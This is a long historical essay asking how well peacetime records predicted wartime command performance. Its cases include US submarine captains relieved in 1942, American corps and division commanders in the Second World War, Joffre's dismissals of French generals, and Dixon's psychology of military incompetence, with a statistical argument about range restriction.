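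Thomas Withers, who took over the Pacific Fleet's submarines in January 1941, described his training methods in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. Some of his captains doubted that aircraft were a threat, so he took them flying over submerged boats. In good conditions they could see a boat 125 feet down. When a few officers called this a fluke, he had the planes drop small firecracker bombs, and some crews found the bombs on deck when they surfaced. Withers wanted hits as well as concealment. He suspended some peacetime rules and sent boats on long practice patrols, but he still stressed that the target must never see the attacker.

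Staying hidden made sense in the exercise. The captain was attacking warships protected by destroyers and aircraft, and in a real battle an escort that saw him might well have sunk him. Hiding also had few drawbacks. The target was taking part in the exercise, so he did not have to search an ocean for it, and if he missed because he had aimed by sound, no enemy cargo reached port as a result.

Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the navy ordered its submarines to sink all Japanese shipping, including merchant ships. Captains now had to find their targets, which they could not see from a hundred feet down. The boats from Manila stayed deep during the day and surfaced at night. Ransom, an independent historian, writes that this severely cut the distance at which they could detect a ship and slowed their journeys to and from their patrol areas. The danger was also often smaller than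 captains had learned to expect. Hoffman describes the Japanese navy of 1942 as short of radar and anti-submarine expertise. A retired submariner, writing in the Naval Submarine League's *Submarine Command in Transition to War*, recalls that staying at periscope depth all day counted as an innovation. It gave captains more targets, and he thinks they had greatly exaggerated the risk from aircraft. A captain who kept to the peacetime rule gave up many more chances to attack than he had in the exercises, often for less protection.

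Seven American submarines were lost in 1942, and Hoffman counts 350 patrols that year, so roughly one patrol in fifty ended in a loss. That looks like a low risk, though it might have been higher if the captains had been bolder.

Ransom rejects the popular belief that captains relied on aiming by sound alone. The method accounted for less than 7 per cent of the attacks that the Manila boats made between December 1941 and March 1942. Most captains seem to have distrusted it and used their periscopes. But a list of attacks leaves out the ships that passed unseen above a submerged boat, so the habit of staying deep may have done more harm than sound attacks did.

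Some of the captains' caution also came from their orders. When the Manila boats left for their first patrols, senior officers told the captains to proceed cautiously, and one said of the crews, "Bring them back." At Pearl Harbor, Withers met each captain before he sailed, urged him to be aggressive but not rash, and told him to come home if his boat was damaged. He wanted to avoid heavy losses at the start of what he expected to be a long war. When the main Japanese invasion force reached Lingayen Gulf in the Philippines two weeks after the war began, the Manila headquarters radioed captains to push in. Only one boat, S-38, got into the gulf and sank a ship. Destroyers detected the others and drove them off, so the fear of escorts that captains had learned in peacetime was sometimes justified.

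### Blair's forty and Junge's twenty-nine

The usual account of the captains comes from Clay Blair's *Silent Victory* (1975), for which he interviewed many veterans. Blair wrote that the navy relieved about 40 of its 135 submarine captains in 1942, or almost 30 per cent, for poor health, battle fatigue or failure to produce results, "mostly the last". People who repeat the figure often round it up to a third.

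For *The First Skipper Problem*, Junge, a navy captain who taught at the Naval War College, went back to the patrol records and the lists of commanding officers. Junge found that Blair clearly identified only 29 of the 40 captains he said were relieved. From the records, Junge confirmed 29 reliefs among 131 captains, or 22 per cent.

| Reason for relief | Captains |
|---|---|
| Poor patrols | 14 |
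| Physical or mental health | 10 |
| Bad planning or bad luck | 3 |
| Not recorded | 2 |
| Total | 29 |

By this count, the navy relieved about one captain in nine for poor results. Ransom's figures for the Manila boats show a similar split. Their commander, John Wilkes, relieved eight captains during the campaign: four for lack of results, three at their own request and one for medical reasons.

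Junge's total is better documented than Blair's, but it may be a little low. A superior who wanted to spare a man's feelings could move him to another job without recording why, and Blair's witnesses might have remembered such cases. The categories also overlap. Callaghan made two attacks and scored no hits on his only war patrol in Porpoise. He reported that he had fired one of the shots only because he was too exhausted to think properly, and he later told Blair that he had every quality a wartime captain needed except stamina. It is hard to say whether his superiors removed him for poor health or poor results. Age probably contributed to cases like his, since slow promotion had left many captains over forty when the war began.

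Five of the fourteen captains relieved for poor patrols later commanded submarines again, which suggests that the navy did not consider them hopeless, though it does not show that they then did well. Junge also points out that four of the fourteen had won the Navy Cross on the same patrols that were supposed to have been unproductive. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Withers admitted that some early crosses went to performances that would not have earned one later. The Navy Cross was the only medal he had to give, and he wanted to raise morale.

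### Torpedoes that did not explode

A captain's superiors judged him largely by the ships he sank, and in 1942 his sinkings depended heavily on the Mark 14 torpedo. It had three faults: the first hid the second, and the second hid the third.

The Mark 14 torpedo ran too deep. When captains complained, the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for torpedoes, tested it, found an error of only four feet and blamed the crews. According to HistoryNet, the bureau was testing with a practice head lighter than the real warhead, and its depth recorder was off by the same amount as the torpedo's depth control. Charles Lockwood, who had taken over the submarines in Australia, bought a fishing net in the summer of 1942 and had a submarine fire through it. A torpedo set for ten feet cut the net at twenty-five. On 1 August the bureau conceded that the Mark 14 ran ten to twelve feet deeper than its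 setting.

The magnetic exploder also failed. It was supposed to detect a ship's magnetic field and set off the warhead under the keel, but it often went off early or not at all. The bureau had tested it off New England, where the magnetic field around a ship differs from that in the southern Pacific, and had kept it so secret that few sailors knew how it should behave. On 24 July 1943 Lockwood, by then in charge at Pearl Harbor, ordered his captains to disconnect it.

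On the same day, the submarine Tinosa crippled a large Japanese tanker and then fired nine more torpedoes at it from close range while it lay still, but none exploded. Lockwood's men dropped concrete-filled warheads onto steel plates from ninety feet and found that the contact exploder, which was supposed to work when the torpedo struck a hull, failed in seven out of ten square hits because the impact jammed the firing pin. At 45 degrees the failure rate halved, and at a more glancing angle the exploder always worked. A captain who had taken up the textbook position and aimed perfectly was therefore the most likely to hit a ship without sinking it. The bureau had found a similar weakness in the 1930s and fitted a stronger spring, which solved the problem for the torpedoes then in use but not for the faster Mark 14.

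Peacetime firing practice could hardly have revealed any of this. Edward Beach, who served in the submarine Trigger, explains in American Heritage's *Culpable Negligence* that crews mostly fired torpedoes without explosives and scored a hit when one passed under the target. A torpedo that ran ten feet too deep would have passed that test. The navy occasionally allowed a live shot, but failure could damage a captain's career, so crews prepared the torpedo more carefully than anyone could have in war.

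Beach thinks torpedo failures made cautious captains even more cautious, because they lost confidence when they attacked and sank nothing. They also had good reason to be careful, since a torpedo that failed to sink its target could reveal the submarine's position to an escort.

### Empty seas

Junge counts almost 200 patrols in the first year of the war. Captains made no attack at all on 76 of them, and only 64 produced a confirmed sinking. (Hoffman's total of 350 suggests that Junge's figures cover only part of the force.)

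Some captains made no attacks because their superiors had sent them to the wrong place. In January 1942 the Japanese were already taking the Dutch East Indies, but the Manila boats spent about 60 per cent of their patrol days around the Philippines and in the South China Sea. Headquarters had no aircraft left for scouting, so it was often reacting to landings that had already happened. In April, Wilkes's chief of staff, James Fife, recommended in a long report that submarines wait along the shipping lanes instead of at the ports where voyages began and ended. Blair put the main blame for 1942 on a "failure of imagination" among the admirals, though people quote this less often than what he wrote about the forty captains.

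A captain's results depended heavily on where he served. American submarines made 114 patrols in the Atlantic during the war and sank a ship on five of them. Junge found no record that the navy relieved any Atlantic captain for poor results, presumably because the captains' superiors knew there was little to sink.

In the Pacific, the submarine force began relieving captains who sank too little over two patrols, according to Powers, a navy lieutenant who compared how the submarine and surface fleets adapted. By Junge's figures, about one patrol in three sank a ship. If all captains had been equally good and each patrol's result independent of the others, nearly half of the captains would have sunk nothing on two patrols in a row. The navy can't have applied such a rule strictly in 1942, since it relieved only fourteen men for poor patrols. It must also have used other evidence, such as patrol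 reports and what a captain's own officers said about him.

### Wahoo under Kennedy and Morton

The submarine Wahoo allows a closer comparison because two captains took it to war within a few months of each other, with the same executive officer, Richard O'Kane, and the same faulty torpedoes.

Marvin Kennedy was the first captain of USS *Wahoo*. On his opening patrol, from August to October 1942, he failed to get into position to attack a seaplane tender and a light carrier. He sank one freighter after firing many torpedoes, only one of which exploded. O'Kane later said that Kennedy had missed several chances because he was not aggressive enough. Kennedy claimed to have sunk a freighter and a submarine on his second patrol, but Cox (2018), in *Loss of USS Wahoo (SS-238) and Lieutenant Commander "Mush" Morton*, reports that post-war checks confirmed neither. The navy replaced him after that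 patrol.

His successor, Dudley Morton, had lost a command earlier that year. Morton's superior had found his boat, Dolphin, filthy and thought him incapable of fixing her problems. Morton believed nobody could, and privately called her a death trap. He was rescued by John Brown, a senior officer who knew him and had also played football at the Naval Academy. The only reasons Brown could give for his choice were Morton's football and "the way Morton shakes hands". Marshall had relied on a similar impression when he saw determination in the face of Fredendall, who went on to fail, so Morton's success does little to recommend choosing commanders this way.

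In January 1943 Morton took Wahoo into the harbour at Wewak, New Guinea, using a school atlas as a chart. He fired four torpedoes at a destroyer and missed, waited as it charged him, and crippled it with his last loaded bow torpedo. Two days later he attacked a group of four ships and sank three. He came home after 23 days with no torpedoes left, when a normal patrol lasted at least 60 days. He had sunk 19 ships by October, when a Japanese air and surface attack sank Wahoo with all 79 of her crew.

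Kennedy and Morton patrolled different waters, two patrols are a small sample, and O'Kane, who admired Morton, was not a neutral witness. Even so, the change was so large and quick that it is hard to put it all down to luck, and the torpedoes can't explain it. But in August 1943 Morton attacked nine ships in the Sea of Japan and sank none, because torpedo after torpedo ran wild or failed to explode. If that had been his first patrol in Wahoo, his superiors might have concluded that his time in Dolphin had been a fair measure of him.

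The navy prized Morton's boldness, but it also showed in January, when he sank a transport and then had his crew fire on its lifeboats. Accounts differ on who shot first. Nobody in Wahoo knew that hundreds of the people aboard the transport were Indian prisoners of war.

Kennedy later commanded the destroyer Guest and won a Silver Star for his part in the Battle of the Philippine Sea and the fighting at Guam and the Palau Islands. He had already won one in Wahoo, for the patrol that led to his removal. Junge argues from careers like this that the relieved captains were not cowards, and in Kennedy's case he is surely right. But a destroyer captain usually fights alongside other ships, under a senior officer who decides where they go. Kennedy's success in Guest is therefore not much evidence that he was good at commanding a submarine, where he had to find the enemy and decide whether to attack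 on his own. Morton's superior had removed him over the state of his boat, so his story doesn't show that the navy was wrong to remove cautious men.

### What had changed by 1944

Holwitt's figures for ships and submarines lost, set beside Junge's for captains relieved, show how far the force improved.

| Year | Japanese ships sunk (Holwitt) | US submarines lost (Holwitt) | Captains relieved (Junge) |
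|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 180 | 7 | 29 |
| 1943 | 335 | 15 | 18 |
| 1944 | 603 | 19 | 8 |

Junge also looks at patrols that made ten or more attacks. In 1942 there were three, which made 35 attacks and sank 13 ships. In 1944 there were eleven, which made 120 attacks and sank 65. The share of attacks that sank a ship rose from about 37 per cent to 54 per cent, and better torpedoes probably account for much of that. The larger change is how often captains found enough targets to attack ten times. By 1944 the force had better radar, detailed intelligence from decoded Japanese messages about where merchant ships were going, and younger captains who had learned to attack at night.

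Junge concludes that relieving captains, whether 29 or 40 of them, made little difference. The fall in reliefs fits his view, since a navy with working torpedoes had fewer failures to punish. It would fit Blair's equally well if the navy had already removed the unsuitable men. Powers rejects the argument that good intelligence and good torpedoes would have brought success under almost any captain. Decoded messages could put a submarine in the right area, but the captain still had to find the ships and risk an attack. Even with this help, captains who kept to pre-war methods had serious trouble finding merchant ships.

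### What Blair's account still explains

Junge argues that Blair also treated Donald McGregor unfairly. McGregor won a Navy Cross in Gar, made no attacks on his third and fourth patrols, and lost the command in November 1942. Within months the navy promoted him and gave him a new boat, Seahorse. Later in the war he commanded a transport ship, and he retired as a rear admiral.

McGregor's patrol in Seahorse, however, supports Blair. His executive officer, Slade Cutter, had already seen combat in another submarine and kept urging him to attack. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Confidence in Our Team*, McGregor would not attack ships whose escorts might have sonar, called Cutter crazy in front of the crew, and finally ordered him to stay in his cabin. The navy relieved McGregor again and gave the boat to Cutter, who became one of the most successful captains of the war.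 By then McGregor had made five war patrols, and Cutter had been telling him that his fears were exaggerated. Peacetime training can't explain why he was still so cautious in 1943 when others had changed, though it may explain his caution at the start.

Some captains seem hardly to have needed to change. The captains of Stingray, Trout and Guardfish, the only three to make ten or more attacks on a single patrol in 1942, had risen through the same peacetime navy and fired the same torpedoes as the others. Beach, who called the early captains "what they had been trained to be", also wrote that a few were aggressive from the start.

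Junge is probably right about most of the captains who came home with nothing in 1942, and Blair about a smaller number whom the navy had good reason to replace. The exercises taught capable officers to stay deep, which made them lose targets in wartime. They also gave superiors no way to tell which officers would drop the habit, because a captain who stayed deep out of fear would have earned the same good marks as one who was following the rules. Powers notes that the navy never found a satisfactory way to pick submarine captains in advance, and kept sending them to sea and replacing the ones who failed.

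## How often was peacetime judgement wrong?

Junge had a list of all 131 submarine captains, so he could calculate that the navy relieved about one in nine for poor patrols. People who write about failed generals more often begin with the failures. A reader who meets only McClellan, Fredendall and Dawley may conclude that a good peacetime record is worthless, or even a bad sign. To test that, a historian needs the base rate, the share of all comparable appointments that failed.

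### The thirty-four corps commanders

Berlin's study of American corps commanders in the Second World War covers all thirty-four who led a corps in battle, whether they did well or badly. Seven of them lost command of their corps before the war ended.

| General | When he left his corps | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd Fredendall | March 1943 | Poor dispositions and weak leadership at Kasserine |
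| Ernest Dawley | September 1943 | His superiors' doubts about him at Salerno |
| John Lucas | February 1944 | Clark thought him worn out and too cautious at Anzio |
| Gilbert Cook | August 1944 | Circulatory disease |
| Charles Corlett | October 1944 | Ill health, and slow progress near Aachen |
| John Millikin | March 1945 | Hodges disliked his handling of the Remagen bridgehead |
| Manton Eddy | April 1945 | High blood pressure |

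Cook and Eddy left only because they were ill. Superiors removed the other five, 15 per cent of the thirty-four, at least partly for how they had led. About as many rose to command an army. Berlin names four, and Carlson praises a fifth, Alexander Patch, as an army commander.

Even the figure of five depends on who was judging. Patton had rated Millikin highly. Hodges removed him and then gave him an unsatisfactory report, and Millikin formally objected that the results had justified his decisions. Bradley wrote that Millikin's successor was better qualified for the job, but that the relief should not count against Millikin. Within a month Millikin had a division to command. Patton, Hodges and Bradley each judged him differently, so a relief is only a rough measure of failure.

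The historian Stephen Taaffe got almost the same result from a slightly wider group. According to *Marshall and His Generals* (2012), a Washington Times review of his book, he followed the careers of 38 senior officers. Leaving out Patton, 37 of them led corps, armies or army groups in significant actions, and five of those, about 14 per cent, lost their commands for failing on the battlefield. Taaffe's count adds little independent support to Berlin's, because the two groups overlap heavily and the five failures are probably the same men.

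In both counts, anyone who kept his command is a success, which Carlson thinks is too lenient on the most senior generals. He defines underperformance as missing a critical objective, causing massive and unnecessary casualties, or generally failing in the duties of command. Four of the six generals he studies under that definition (Clark, Bradley, Hodges and Buckner) were never relieved for underperforming. Adding them to Taaffe's five makes nine out of 38, or nearly a quarter. Carlson might have found more if he had assessed the rest, but many people, including Eisenhower, would take Bradley off the list. A fair estimate is that between one in seven and one in four of these generals failed.

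### How many of these were peacetime choices?

Those figures include generals chosen before the army had seen them fight, but it chose some of the thirty-four afterwards. Berlin explains that as more divisions went into combat, leading one became the training for corps command. A general who got a corps late in the war had often led a division in battle first.

According to the dates in Berlin's tables, eighteen of the thirty-four had taken over a corps by the end of 1943. Four of them later lost their corps because of their performance: Fredendall, Dawley, Lucas and Millikin. Of the sixteen appointed after 1943, only Corlett lost his for that reason, and he was also ill. This would be expected if commanding a division in battle was a better test than anything the army could arrange in peacetime. But the evidence is thin, because the earlier men had more time to fail and some of them had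 to fight with troops who had never been in battle. Also, if chance alone had decided which five men failed, four or more of them would have come from the earlier group about one time in five.

Division commanders in Normandy are a clearer test of peacetime judgement, since most were leading a division in battle for the first time. Rawson counts twenty generals who took American divisions into combat there between 6 June and 24 July 1944. Only two had already led their divisions in battle, and another five had fought at a lower level. Their superiors removed four of the twenty that summer, two of them after three days, and also removed one of the replacements.

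One in five is a high rate for a single summer, and it would presumably have risen as the campaign went on. But three days is very little time to judge a general, so some of the four may have been adequate commanders who started badly.

Rawson puts the success rate of the division commanders Marshall and McNair chose at 75 per cent in his summary and 87 per cent in his conclusion. The higher figure counts as successes men who rose to corps command, including some promoted before their divisions had fought. Promotion shows that their superiors thought well of them, but the question is whether that judgement was right. Of the twenty who went into battle, 80 per cent got through the summer without being removed.

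### What the records of the failures looked like

If peacetime records could have predicted which five corps commanders would fail, those five officers' records should differ from the others'. Class rank at West Point did not predict who would reach corps command. Records from the Command and General Staff School at Fort Leavenworth seem more promising, since officers went there in mid-career and studied how to handle large units.

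Berlin lists each man's class rank at Leavenworth. This comparison excludes Cook and Eddy, who gave up command because of illness, Raymond McLain, who took only a three-month course, and James Van Fleet, who never attended. That leaves twenty-five commanders who succeeded and five who failed. Sixteen of the successful men had finished in the top fifth of their class, as had two of those who failed, Fredendall (30th of 151) and Millikin (30th of 245). The successful men had done somewhat better, but if one more of the five had reached the top fifth, the two groups would have been almost level.

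Only three of the thirty-four finished in the lower half at Leavenworth. Of these, Corlett lost his corps, while Oscar Griswold and Innis Swift kept theirs in the Pacific. Swift had come 123rd out of 151 at Leavenworth and 115th out of 124 at West Point. He was also the oldest of the group, taking over his corps at sixty-two.

Oddly, the seven corps commanders who lost their commands, for whatever reason, had all served in France during the First World War. Of the full thirty-four, sixteen had been in combat in France, seven more had served there away from the fighting, and two had gone to Siberia. The other nine, including Bradley, Collins, Ridgway and Truscott, took no part in that war, and none of them lost command of a corps.

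This is weak evidence that service in France made them worse generals. The men who missed the war were generally younger, and youth may have helped them more than inexperience hurt them. An officer with no war record also had to impress his superiors in some other way to reach the same rank, so the nine who did may have been unusually able. In any study limited to people who got the job, a quality can look useless or even harmful because those who lacked it needed other strengths to be chosen.

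### Marshall's eight names

A forecast written down before the event is a fairer test of judgement. In the letter of 26 September 1942 that sent Fredendall to North Africa, Marshall offered Eisenhower eight generals for an important command. Six of them later led a corps or an army in battle.

| General | Later combat command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fredendall | II Corps, Tunisia | Relieved |
| Dawley | VI Corps, Salerno | Relieved |
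| Lucas | VI Corps, Italy | Relieved |
| Hodges | First Army, north-west Europe | Kept his command, but Carlson counts him a failure |
| Simpson | An army in Europe | Kept his command, and Carlson ranks him among the best |
| Griswold | XIV Corps, Pacific | Kept his command |
| Richardson | None | Cannot be scored |
| White | No corps in battle | Cannot be scored |

Robert Richardson never led a corps in battle, so nobody knows how he would have done, which is different from having failed. In the summer of 1942 Marshall meant to give him a corps under MacArthur in the south-west Pacific. According to the Marshall Foundation's *Facets of Command* (2014), Marshall cancelled the appointment when he became convinced that Richardson would work poorly with officers of another nationality. Oddly, Marshall then offered him to Eisenhower, who was preparing a joint operation with the British. Richardson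 later got the Hawaiian command.

Marshall's list did badly, with three failures among six names. If one appointment in seven fails, as in Taaffe's count, six names drawn at random would include three or more failures only about four times in a hundred. Counting Hodges as a failure would raise the total to four.

However, historians pay attention to this letter largely because Eisenhower picked Fredendall from it, so counting Fredendall's failure against the list is a kind of double counting. If we exclude him, two of the other five failed, and chance would produce a result at least that bad about 15% of the time.

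The letter was also only a modest forecast. Marshall wanted an alternative to Hartle, and he did not rank the eight men or call them his best. Patton and Clark, two of the men he rated most highly, were unavailable because they already had parts in the operation. The list is good evidence that Marshall could misjudge several people at once, but it is too short and was compiled too hurriedly to show how often he was wrong in general.

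### McNair's forecasts

Carlson describes another list, drawn up by McNair shortly before Pearl Harbor, of seven corps commanders he thought the best men for command in the coming war. Carlson identifies only two of them, Fredendall and Joseph Stilwell, and writes that the other five did not distinguish themselves. This sounds even worse than the record of Marshall's eight, because one of the seven failed notoriously and five are hardly remembered.

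But a general who stays at home cannot distinguish himself in battle. When the United States entered the war, most of Berlin's thirty-four were still colonels. The men who already commanded a corps in 1941 were mostly from an older group, and younger officers replaced them before the army did much fighting. Unless the other five led troops in battle, their careers, like Richardson's, are no evidence of whether McNair judged well. That leaves Fredendall, who failed, and Stilwell, who played a major part in the war in Asia, which is too few to judge McNair by.

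McNair's comments of 7 October 1941 on individual division commanders are more revealing. Rawson prints his remarks on fourteen of them. McNair called six "untried", "not yet proved" or something similar, and said that he was making "no positive prophecies". He clearly praised four. He thought Patton was good, though a division was probably his limit, and that William Simpson was untried but should do well. He called Alvan Gillem and Henry Baird "new but definitely promising". Patton and Simpson went on to command armies, and Gillem led a corps for twenty-two months without being relieved. Baird never commanded a corps in battle. McNair was right about the three men who were tested in war, except that he set Patton's limit too low.

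McNair's doubts are much harder to check, because none of the six regular infantry commanders he commented on took his division to Normandy. The age limit removed three, two went to staff posts, and one lost his division for poor performance before it had fought. McNair may have been right to hesitate about them, but the army replaced them before they could be tested in battle.

Rawson points out that the twenty-four names McNair sent Marshall in July 1941 included four of the senior American commanders on D-Day: Eisenhower, Bradley, Collins and Gerow. That is impressive, but to judge how good the list was, we would have to trace the careers of all twenty-four, including those who never became well known.

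The same problem affects Marshall's black book of promising officers. Army magazine (2010) associates it with men such as Eisenhower, Bradley, Patton and Ridgway, most of whom Marshall had noticed before he became chief of staff. Carlson, writing about failures, repeats a version that also includes Fredendall, Lucas, Hodges and Buckner. Nobody has found the book, so each writer can name the generals who suit his argument. Measuring Marshall's judgement reliably would require a list fixed before the generals' wartime results were known.

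### Joffre's 162 generals

The largest set of dismissals comes from France. Joseph Joffre commanded the French army when the First World War began in August 1914, and The Irish Times' *Profile* of him says he sacked 162 generals in the first five months, more than one a day.

The number of French generals who lost their posts suggests that the peacetime army had chosen its commanders very badly, but it cannot show how badly. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of generals who held commands in those months, including the replacements, some of whom may have lost their posts in turn. It would require knowing why each general left, since those who were ill or too old for a campaign would have left anyway.

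The French war plan makes it harder to blame individual generals. Joffre, who decided which of them had failed, had also adopted the plan. Plan XVII aimed to win back Alsace and Lorraine, and Joffre believed in all-out attack. In August 1914 his armies attacked there and in the Ardennes, and the Germans drove them back. More than 100,000 French soldiers died that month. France had 280 heavy guns to Germany's 848, and The Irish Times notes that Joffre underestimated the importance of artillery. Even an able general who attacked as ordered would probably have lost.

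Politics had also affected promotion. 1914-1918-online's *Joffre, Joseph Jacques Césaire* (2021), an encyclopedia article, lists the political crises the army went through before Joffre took charge in 1911, including the Affaire des Fiches, a scandal over the war ministry's use of secret files on officers' religion and politics in deciding promotions. If a minister promotes a man for his opinions and the man then fails, his failure is poor evidence of whether soldiers can recognise a good commander in peacetime. The same problem applies to the Union's political generals. Joffre had also moved senior generals around between 1911 and 1914, so he may have dismissed some men from posts he had given them.

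A count of dismissals can miss commanders who were removed without being formally dismissed, such as Joffre himself. By the end of 1916, disappointing results on the Somme and in the Balkans had discredited him. The government gave his command to Robert Nivelle and made Joffre a Marshal of France.

### How many failures should a useful record produce?

Even when a peacetime rating is honest and useful, some of the officers promoted on it will still fail in war. How many fail depends partly on the rating's predictive validity, or how closely it tracks later performance. Statisticians usually express this as a correlation. A correlation of 1 would mean the rating ranked officers exactly by how well they would perform in war, and 0 would mean it was no better than drawing lots.

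The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose an army rates all its officers in peacetime and gives its commands to the top tenth, and that both the ratings and the officers' true ability to command in war follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between rating and war | Top-tenth officers who are below average in war | Top-tenth officers who are among the worst tenth in war |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
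| 0.3 | 29% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 16% | Under 1% |

The average officer in the top tenth has a peacetime rating about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean (a standard deviation is the usual measure of spread). With a correlation of 0.3, his expected performance in war is 0.3 times as far above the mean, or about 0.53 standard deviations. Individuals vary around that expectation with a spread of about 0.95, the square root of 1 minus 0.3 squared. The mean is therefore 0.53 divided by 0.95, or about 0.55 of those spreads, below his expected performance. On a bell curve, that gives him about a 29 per cent chance of performing below the mean in war. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 16 per cent.

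"Below average" here means worse than the average of all the officers the army could have chosen, which is far from disastrous. An army that picked thirty-four corps commanders this way, with a correlation of 0.3, should expect about ten of them to be below average. Choosing them would not have been a mistake, because they had the best ratings available.

If the army had drawn lots, ten in every hundred of its commanders would have come from the worst tenth. The ratings would have cut that to three. Historians would then write about the two or three worst commanders and not about the seven failures the ratings had prevented, so even accurate books could leave readers thinking that the ratings had been useless.

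### Why good records seem not to matter

A second effect, which statisticians call range restriction, makes peacetime records look like a weaker guide to wartime performance than they are. An army gives senior commands only to people with good records, so a comparison among those commanders covers only a narrow range of records. Height, for example, matters a great deal in basketball, but it is a much poorer guide to who plays best among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall.

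In the illustration above, the correlation of 0.3 holds across all the army's officers. Among the top tenth, it shrinks to about 0.13, and a correlation of 0.5 across all officers would shrink to about 0.23. With only thirty-four people, chance will often produce a correlation of 0.17 in either direction, so a historian could easily find no link between ratings and results even though the ratings had helped the army to choose.

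The American corps commanders were a narrower group than that. In 1938 the army had nearly 14,000 officers, and the thirty-four came from the small share who had passed almost every test the army set. Nearly all had finished in the upper half of their class at Leavenworth, twenty-nine had gone on to the Army War College, and every regular officer among them had taught in the army's schools. Unsurprisingly, their class ranks differ little between those who failed and those who succeeded. The same applies to the Civil War generals whom Hippensteel compared.

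Either range restriction or useless ratings could explain the lack of a visible link among the thirty-four Americans, and there is good evidence that the army's efficiency reports were too generous to be of much use. To tell whether the ratings were useful, a historian would have to know how officers with poor records performed in command, but armies try not to give such officers commands.

War sometimes forces armies to appoint commanders they would have passed over in peacetime. In 1861 the Union suddenly needed hundreds of colonels, and it gave a regiment to Ulysses Grant, who had left the army seven years earlier and was working as a clerk in a leather shop in Galena. If the war had been smaller, he would have stayed in the shop, and nobody would have known that the peacetime army had misjudged him.

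## Was the cause the man, the promotion, the training or the situation?

An army that wants fewer commanders to fail needs to know why they fail, because each cause has a different remedy. If peacetime service promotes the wrong kind of person, the army should promote other people. If the training is at fault, new commanders from the same schools will repeat the mistakes. If a general lost mainly through bad luck, removing him achieves nothing.

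### The wrong kind of person

Norman Dixon, a psychologist who had spent ten years as an officer in the Royal Engineers, published *On the Psychology of Military Incompetence* in 1976. According to The Cove, an Australian Army education site, he argued that armed forces may attract a minority of people who are dangerous in high command, and that military life then strengthens their worst traits.

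Dixon attributed these commanders' failures to psychology rather than stupidity. According to *On the Psychology of Military Incompetence*, a reader's review on LibraryThing, he started from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when facts contradict their beliefs. A general who is sure his army is superior may dismiss a report that it is in danger. Dixon thought this was most common in people with an authoritarian personality, who defer to those above them, are hard on those below, and like order for its own sake. Such an officer can do very well in barracks, where superiors value obedience and neatness. Dixon also thought that many bad generals feared failure more than they wanted success.

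One of Dixon's examples is Redvers Buller, who took command of the British forces in South Africa soon after the Boer War began in October 1899. Buller had won the Victoria Cross in 1879 for rescuing men from the Zulus, and had then spent ten years in administrative posts at the War Office. Dixon wrote that Buller had an aversion to reconnaissance and "a dislike of intelligence (in both senses of the word)", according to Robert Reads' *On the Psychology of Military Incompetence*. On 15 December Buller attacked across the Tugela River at Colenso without finding out where the Boers were or where his men could ford it. One brigade marched in close order into a loop of the river, where the Boers fired on it from three sides. Buller lost about 1,100 men and ten guns, and the Boers about 40 men. The next day he suggested to the besieged garrison at Ladysmith that it might have to make terms.

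Buller's defeat has other explanations. Two other British generals, William Gatacre and Lord Methuen, had lost battles earlier the same week. All three were attacking men they could hardly see, who had magazine rifles and smokeless powder, and it would be a coincidence if all three also shared a character flaw. Buller himself had said that he was better suited to be second-in-command. After two more failures, he learned to advance in stages with close artillery support, and he relieved Ladysmith at the end of February 1900. The historian Thomas Pakenham gives him a good deal of credit for this in *The Boer War* (1979).

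Sandhurst's *On the Psychology of Military Incompetence* (2012), a guide from the British army's officer academy, notes that much of Dixon's evidence comes from the late-Victorian and Edwardian army, so some readers may doubt that it applies today. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing On the Psychology of Military Incompetence* argues that the book is still useful, citing Dixon's account of Singapore, where British commanders deflected criticism of the island's poor defences without improving them.

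Dixon's method of starting from the failures is a bigger problem than the age of his cases. To show that authoritarian officers make worse generals, he would have needed to assess successful generals in the same way. Shmuel Gonen, an Israeli general who failed in 1973, had a reputation for punishing soldiers harshly over unpolished boots, as Dixon would expect. But George Patton, a successful general, fined soldiers for not wearing their helmets and ties when he took over Fredendall's corps in Tunisia.

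### Promotion beyond a proven level

In 1969 Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull half-jokingly proposed that people in a hierarchy rise until they reach a job they cannot do. Their "Peter principle" fits John Bell Hood, one of the Confederacy's best brigade and division commanders. In July 1864 Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, was considering giving Hood command of the army defending Atlanta and asked Robert E. Lee for his opinion. Lee, who had commanded Hood for over a year, called him "a bold fighter" but was "doubtful as to other qualities necessary".

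Davis appointed Hood anyway. Hood attacked Sherman three times in nine days and failed each time, and Atlanta fell in September. He then invaded Tennessee. At Franklin on 30 November he sent his infantry across open ground against entrenched troops and lost more than 6,000 men in a few hours. Two weeks later a Union army wrecked what remained of his force at Nashville.

Lee's warning makes this one of the few failures that someone clearly predicted. But more than Hood's rank had changed. He had lost the use of an arm at Gettysburg and lost a leg at Chickamauga. He also faced a much larger army, and President Davis had appointed him because he wanted a general who would attack it.

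Gonen's case is better documented. In the Six-Day War of 1967 he led an armoured brigade across the Sinai desert to the Suez Canal and became a national hero. In July 1973 he took over Southern Command, which was responsible for the whole Egyptian front. He expected Egypt to attack at six in the evening on 6 October and had told his tanks to move to their final positions at four, but the attack began at about two.

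On the night of 7 October David Elazar, the chief of staff, approved a limited counter-attack. Avraham Adan's division would drive south, staying at least three kilometres from the canal to avoid the Egyptians' anti-tank missiles, while Ariel Sharon's division waited in reserve. Shortly after midnight Gonen changed the plan and told Adan to approach the Israeli strongpoints on the canal and prepare to cross it. In the morning Gonen took one of Adan's brigades for another task. He then reported that the Egyptians were close to collapse and sent Sharon south. Adan's battalions attacked one at a time, and two of them lost eighteen tanks each within minutes. By evening Adan's division had gone from 183 tanks to about 100.

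Elazar complained that he could not get Gonen to think about the next day because Gonen was absorbed in the current fighting. On 10 October, Elazar put Haim Bar-Lev, a former chief of staff, in charge of the front and kept Gonen as Bar-Lev's deputy. JTA's *Segment of Agranat Committee Report Released*, a news agency's account of the official inquiry, says the panel judged Gonen an outstanding division commander but inadequate for commanding larger formations in battle.

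Hood and Gonen had excellent war records, as Burnside and Hooker did, rather than reputations made only in peacetime. Success in battle at one level of command is therefore also only moderate evidence of success at the next.

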